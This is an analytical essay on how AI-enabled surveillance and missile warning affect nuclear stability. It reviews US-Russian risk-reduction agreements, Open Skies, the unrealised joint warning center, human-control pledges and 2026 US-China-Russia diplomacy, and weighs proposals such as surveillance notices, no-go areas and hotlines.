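In the earlier first-strike example, a state that had found most of its opponent's launchers would strike first at a 30 percent chance of an incoming attack, instead of 80 percent. In the first table, alarms from two independent detectors put that chance at about 50 percent, which is enough for a strike at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. A country that hides its launchers can therefore protect itself from a false alarm in its opponent's warning system, which it cannot inspect or repair.

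Survivable forces also give a government that is confident in them more time to decide. If it expects its submarines to survive an attack, it doesn't have to judge within minutes whether a radar warning is correct, and can wait to see whether any warheads land. This gives a reviewer more opportunity to dispute the warning than any improvement in calibration would.

Decoys are cheap, but submarines take years to build, and most of a fleet is in port for maintenance or training at any time. Launchers that spend more time outside their garrisons are harder to guard and more likely to have accidents. If they leave only in a crisis, the move can look like preparation to fire, so small, regular peacetime patrols are safer. The opponent can then train its software to treat a launcher on the road as normal, although an attacker could use the same patrols as cover.

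Verification is difficult because the opponent should know that the forces would survive but not where they are. It can infer from empty berths at a submarine base that some boats are at sea, and it can watch crews dig tunnels. But if the decoys are convincing, it cannot check how many launchers are real, so it may assume they all are and build more weapons of its own.

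## Agreements and procedures between governments

On 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces in response to the attacks. American officials worried that Russia would notice and be alarmed. The crash at the Pentagon had cut the usual military links, so they used a line the State Department had run since 1988 to tell the Russian defense ministry that the alert was "not directed at Russia", according to TIME.

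That line belongs to a set of arrangements that Washington and Moscow began making in 1971. They were not made with AI in mind, but they address much the same problem, in which one state's sensors pick up what looks like an attack, or preparation for one, and the other state has an innocent explanation to offer.

### Notice of strange signals and planned launches

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, which has no end date, on 30 September 1971. The U.S. State Department's text covers confusing signals as well as accidents with weapons. Article 3 requires each side to notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. Urgent messages go mainly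 through the hotline between the two capitals.

Outsiders know little about how often either side has used Article 3. It could clear up incidents like one in 1975, when American warning satellites detected intense infrared light from the western Soviet Union and press reports claimed that the Soviets were blinding the satellites with lasers. American analysts traced the light to gas pipeline fires, which Moscow could have confirmed in one message.

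A state that reports a strange detection to its opponent also reveals that its warning system is having trouble interpreting it, and roughly what that system can detect. The Soviet Union kept its satellite false alarm of September 1983 secret for years.

As worded, Article 3 would presumably apply to a warning system that uses AI, and feeding false data to such a system would count as interference. The article does not cover software that searches images for mobile launchers, because that is not missile warning. The two governments could extend it under Article 7, which provides for amendments. A useful addition would require each side to tell the other when its software has produced a false warning that changed the readiness of its forces. China is not a party and would need a separate agreement.

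Missile tests can also cause false alarms. The 1988 *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, published by the U.S. State Department, requires each side to announce every launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. For a launch from a submarine, the notice has to name only a body of water or a quarter of an ocean, so the other side can expect the missile without learning the submarine's exact location.

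The United States and Russia have used this agreement regularly. Russia promised to keep sending launch notices even when it suspended its participation in New START in 2023. Russia and China signed a similar agreement in 2009, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021), a joint study by American and Russian experts. China has no such agreement with the United States, though it gave Washington some notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

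A launch notice also has to reach the people who watch the radar. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket, but the message never got to the radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase that links the Russian president to the nuclear forces. Software could help by checking each detection against a list of announced launches.

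Launch notices are hard to abuse. If a state announced a test toward empty ocean and then fired at a city, radar would show the missile leaving the announced path. Few promises about surveillance can be checked this way.

### The rule that protected spy satellites

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and offensive missiles in an interim agreement. In both, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", meaning satellites and other sensors that can check compliance from outside a country's territory. Each also promised not to conceal weapons in ways that impeded these checks, though neither had to change how it already built and overhauled them.

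Later treaties repeated the rule, and both governments relied on it for half a century. It made one kind of surveillance legitimate, because Moscow had accepted that American satellites would observe Soviet missile bases.

Mobile launchers were harder to count because they rely on concealment to survive. As a compromise, START I, signed in 1991, let each side ask the other up to seven times a year to display the launchers at selected bases in the open, with the roofs of their shelters pulled back. The pictures were good enough for counting the launchers but couldn't be used to target them once they drove away.

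The rule on satellites depended on a similar delay, the time needed to interpret their pictures. It protected satellites only as tools of verification, but no treaty could control what else a state did with the pictures. As AI shortens that time, a satellite protected for verification may also become well suited to aiming missiles.

The last American-Russian treaty to contain the rule was New START, which expired on 5 February 2026. Dawn reported that its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads on each side ended with the treaty. President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to extend the limits, called the treaty "badly negotiated" and asked for a "modernized" one, according to CGTN's *U.S.-Russia military talks to resume as Trump calls for 'modernized' nuclear deal* (2026). American officials want any successor to include China. On the day New START expired, the two governments agreed to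 resume high-level military contacts, which they had suspended shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 (AFP, *Russia, US agree to resume military contacts at Ukraine talks*, 2026).

Without the treaty's data exchanges, each side depends more on its satellites to count the other's weapons, but no arms control treaty between them now forbids jamming those satellites. Relying more on surveillance that has less legal protection can increase the risk that one side misreads the other's actions.

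### Surveillance by invitation

The Open Skies Treaty came closer than any other agreement to regulating surveillance. Signed in 1992, it took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 member states. A member could fly an unarmed aircraft over any part of another's territory on 72 hours' notice. The observed state's experts inspected the cameras beforehand, and its officers rode along. The treaty barred cameras from showing details smaller than 30 cm, and radar from showing details smaller than 3 meters. Any member could obtain copies of the pictures.

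Members carried out more than 1,500 of these flights. The United States left in November 2020, after complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left a year later. The other members kept the treaty going, but it no longer covers either of the two largest nuclear powers.

Thomas Schelling feared that an inspector who watched continuously would always know where to aim. The Open Skies Treaty avoided this problem because crews had to land before anyone could process their pictures, and by then a mobile launcher could be hundreds of kilometers away. AI would count the weapons in the pictures faster, but a launcher would still have time to move before the analysis began.

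Commercial satellites now supply sharp images far more often, so the treaty's pictures would add little. The treaty also had political value because the observed state knew exactly what the other had seen, which a state watched by a spy satellite never knows.

### The joint warning center

In September 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share data from their missile warning systems. As a trial run, the two militaries planned a temporary center in Colorado to watch for false alarms, because many people feared that computers would mishandle the date at the start of 2000. The two countries' defense chiefs settled the terms in September 1999, when relations were still poor after NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The United States paid, and up to twenty Russian officers were to arrive in December, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia, United States Reach Agreement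 on Missile Early Warning Center*.

The Colorado center worked, and on 4 June 2000 Clinton and Putin signed an agreement for a permanent one in Moscow, which Americans and Russians would staff together around the clock. The White House's *Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Warning Center* (2000) called it the first permanent joint operation involving the two countries' military personnel.

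Under the *Memorandum of Agreement* (White House, 2000), each side would report the time, general missile type, launch area and direction of every missile launch it detected, and if possible the expected place and time of impact. The reports would arrive in near real time where possible, and neither side would reveal which sensor had supplied them. The exchange would grow in phases.

| Phase | Launches that each side would report |
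|---|---|
| I | Long-range land-based and submarine-launched missiles of either country, and nearly all of their space rockets |
| II | Also their other ballistic missiles with a range above 1,500 km or a peak height above 500 km |
| III | Also other countries' missiles and space rockets heading toward either country, and any foreign launch that the other side might misread |

Such a center would have helped much more with false alarms about launches from third countries than with false alarms about an American attack. If a Russian satellite appeared to detect missiles rising from North Dakota, the Americans in Moscow would say that nobody had launched anything, but they would say the same during a real attack, so their denial would be weak evidence. If the suspicious object came from Norway or North Korea, Russia could compare the American track with its own, and Washington would have little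 reason to lie.

The center never opened. The agreement left taxes for later and prohibited construction until the two sides had settled who would pay for damages. Three years into the plan, Fox News reported that Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, still hoped to open the building for testing at the end of 2002 if diplomats could resolve both matters within two months. The diplomats could not resolve them in time.

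In 2006 the United States and Russia settled a similar liability dispute over a plutonium project, which raised hopes for the center. But by then the United States was planning to put ten missile interceptors in Poland. Two Russian officials said in April 2007 that Moscow would lose interest in the center if Washington went ahead, because Russia did not want to reveal sensitive details of its warning system to a country that was building defenses nearby. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* reports that American officials were surprised.

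Lawyers were still negotiating a year later, when the leaked U.S. State Department cable *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008) recorded a day of talks in Moscow. When the Russians asked what damage the Americans had in mind, the examples included a drunken visitor wrecking the computers and an accident in the parking lot. The delegations provisionally agreed that their governments would not sue each other. They could not agree to exempt American contractors from liability, because the Russian foreign ministry did not think it could ask parliament to do this for foreign firms. The Americans hoped to discuss taxes in August, the month Russia went to war with Georgia.

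Washington also offered to share warning data at centers in Moscow or near Brussels, but this offer led to nothing either. It was part of a wider package on missile defense that the National Academies Press describes.

Disputes over taxes and liability explain part of the early delay, but they seem too minor to explain all of it. The same governments arranged the Colorado center in a few months, when they had a fixed deadline, an American site and American money. The Moscow center had no deadline, and neither government wanted it enough to compromise. Once American missile defense became the main dispute, Russia saw sharing warning data as helping that defense.

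Russia may have lost more from this than it expected. Its warning satellites had stopped working by 2014, according to the National Academy of Sciences, so American satellite data would have been most useful then. But Russia also seized Crimea that year, and Washington might well have cut off the data in response.

### Human control over nuclear use

Recent diplomacy on AI has concentrated on who may order a nuclear launch. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed no joint document, and each government published its own summary of the meeting. American and Chinese experts had already discussed the idea in unofficial talks. Brookings (2025), which helped organize the talks, credits them with finding agreement on it. The experts had also compiled a glossary, because they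 kept using the same words to mean different things.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI, with only Russia and North Korea opposed. In late 2025 it adopted another on the risks of AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons, which asked nuclear-armed states to affirm that humans would stay in control. More than 110 states voted for the second resolution, while the United States and Russia voted against it. Neither resolution is legally binding. According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly promised human control in some form.

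These promises concern one step in a long process.

| Step | Does a promise of human control over nuclear use cover it? |
|---|---|
| AI finds and follows an opponent's mobile launchers | No |
| AI combines sensor data and reports an attack | No |
| Conventional missiles destroy the launchers | No |
| Leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Yes |

Even if both governments kept their promise that a person will make any nuclear decision, American software could still locate every Chinese launcher, and an American commander could attack them with conventional missiles. Knowing that a human would order the attack gives the crew of a mobile launcher little reason to feel safer. The nuclear decision would remain with a person, but that person would be making it under more pressure or on the basis of a false warning.

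A broad reading of the UN resolution might also cover early threat detection, since SIPRI includes it among the uses of AI in nuclear command. It would still not cover surveillance by conventional forces, which can find the same launchers.

The promise is also hard to verify. In the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, an interviewer asked Michael Horowitz how credible such commitments could be when any use of AI in nuclear command is "really hard to verify." Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have no agreed definitions or means of holding one another to account. If governments honor it, the promise still rules out the automated launch threats that Schwartz and Horowitz tested in their experiments.

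### Talks in 2026

Washington and Beijing held one official meeting on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue.

In September, before Xi's return visit, two members of the unofficial expert talks published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed that neither country let AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither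 government had publicly endorsed the proposals when AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarized them.

These ideas go further than the Lima statement because they would limit nuclear launches and also attacks on command systems. They do not cover spying on command networks, which can look the same as an attack. Limiting both spying and attacks would reassure the network's owner more, but neither country's intelligence services would welcome it.

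Trump and Xi ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). By late November, the two governments were moving ahead with both the AI safety dialogue and an emergency channel, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*

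On 19 November 2026 Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point declaration. The official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons. In the last point the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not address AI, early warning or surveillance.

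The sentence about nuclear war already appeared in the preamble of the 1988 launch notification agreement, and the same three countries repeated it with Britain and France in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The promised three-way dialogue is newer, but the leaders set no date for it and announced no talks on reducing weapons. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration's value depends on what officials put on the dialogue's agenda, and misread surveillance would fit easily under "nuclear risks".

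### Announcing surveillance in advance

SIPRI suggests notification regimes as one way to reduce the nuclear risks of military AI. Governments could base a regime for surveillance on the 1988 agreement. For example, a state that planned to double its reconnaissance flights for an exercise would announce the dates and the general region a day ahead.

Whether announcing increases in surveillance would reassure the watched state depends on how an attacker would behave. In an example with invented numbers, the watched state thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its opponent is preparing a first strike. An attacker would certainly increase its surveillance. A peaceful opponent does so in 20 percent of weeks and announces nine out of ten of these increases. If no increases were announced, seeing one would raise the watched state's estimate to about 5 percent.

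| How often an attacker would send a false notice | Chance of attack after an announced increase | Chance of attack after an unannounced increase |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 34% |
| Half the time | 3% | 20% |
| 90% of the time, like a peaceful state | 5% | 5% |

If attackers send false notices as readily as peaceful states send true ones, the notices are worthless. An attacker might prefer to stay silent, because a notice draws attention to the region a day early, but sending one takes almost no effort. The table also shows that the better the notices work, the more alarming an unannounced flight becomes, so an official who forgets to send a notice could cause a scare.

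Military planners would object that the other side would learn from a notice when to hide. That would be a real loss for planners trying to find conventional missiles, but a smaller one for those who only want to know whether nuclear launchers are preparing to fire. Satellites already follow predictable orbits, so a notice that named only a wide region, as the 1988 agreement allows for submarines, would reveal little more.

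### No-go areas

The 1989 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on preventing dangerous military activities is a precedent for keeping forces at a distance by treaty. Under it, the two countries could mark out areas where their forces would take special care near each other. They also promised not to interfere with each other's command networks in ways that could cause harm.

Governments could agree to keep surveillance drones a set distance from nuclear bases, which the watched state can check by radar. The watching state would give up little by staying away from missile silos, because everyone knows where they are. It would give up much more at a base that also holds conventional missiles, and would probably stop complying there in a war.

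Mobile launchers are kept at known garrisons but would drive to unknown places in a crisis. If China asked for a no-go area around its dispersal sites, it would reveal their locations to the United States. Such an area can therefore protect launchers best in peacetime, when they are in garrison and the country that owns them is least worried about an attack.

### A hotline that someone answers

Jiang's hotline would let one government tell the other that an unusual AI operation was an accident, was unauthorized or was still under investigation. A government could also use it to report that a drone had drifted toward a submarine base after a software fault.

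China and the United States already have a military crisis line, but Chinese officials refused to take their American counterparts' calls during a surveillance incident in early 2023. A Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, passing over Montana, where the US Air Force keeps nuclear missiles in silos. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have chosen a response, which "may take days if not longer". That would be too slow after a missile warning, which leaves only minutes to respond.

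The American message of September 2001 suggests a partial answer, because it needed no reply. Governments could agree on standard messages, similar to launch notices, that a duty officer may send and receive without permission. Beijing would still have to let junior officers use them. The 2001 message was unusually easy to believe because the reason for the alert was on television. A message saying that software had sent a drone off course would come with no such proof, and a suspicious reader might treat it as a cover story.

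### Sharing warning data among three powers

David Heiner proposes reviving the joint center and eventually adding China (*Missile Defense, The Future of Arms Control, and the Three-Body Problem*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). The three countries would share launch data in real time, filtered to protect secrets, and observe one another's interceptor tests. The center would support a broader agreement allowing states to build limited ground-based defenses only as they cut their offensive missiles.

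The shared data could help China in particular, since it has few warning satellites and is building a force that may launch on warning. The United States would also benefit if the data prevented a Chinese false alarm. Opponents can reply that sharing data would make launch on warning more workable and more attractive. Shared reports would also show each side how quickly the other detects a launch and where its coverage has gaps, which would be useful to an attacker. The 2000 agreement partly addressed this by concealing which sensor had made each detection. Deliberate delays of a minute or two would conceal more but make the data less useful in an emergency.

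Heiner's larger bargain looks much less likely than the data exchange. It excludes defenses in space because nobody could tell them apart from preparations for a first strike, so the United States would have to abandon the orbital interceptors of Golden Dome. In 2021, the National Academy of Sciences judged that even much smaller steps, such as a jointly run radar or a center for coordinating space and cyber operations, needed more trust than the two governments had.

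### China's reluctance to be transparent

China has the strongest reasons to refuse such agreements. Heiner reports that it sees Western transparency proposals as ways to probe its capabilities and limit its rise. Because its arsenal is smaller than its rivals', it gains some safety from their uncertainty about its capabilities. According to the Arms Control Association, China's November 2025 arms control white paper repeated that the United States and Russia have a "special and primary" responsibility to cut their forces first.

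States with small arsenals have a real reason for secrecy. A state with 100 launchers loses more by revealing ten of them than a state with 1,000 does, and better American software makes each remaining secret more valuable. Heiner draws the opposite conclusion, that states lose less by being open as AI makes hiding harder. That would be true if hiding no longer worked at all. While it still partly works, a government will probably protect the secrets it has left, and China's apparent work on radar jammers suggests this.

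The objection applies far less to information about launches than to information about arsenals. Announcing an upcoming missile launch does not disclose how many other missiles exist or where they are. China has accepted such announcements with Russia since 2009. It also devoted a chapter of the white paper to new fields such as AI. Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* interprets this as a move toward a more active role in arms control.

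A launch notification agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore be a realistic first task for the dialogue that the three leaders promised in Shenzhen. It would not restrict AI-based tracking of launchers, but each side could check the other's notices with its own radars, and officers on both sides would get used to exchanging messages before they had to explain a stray drone.
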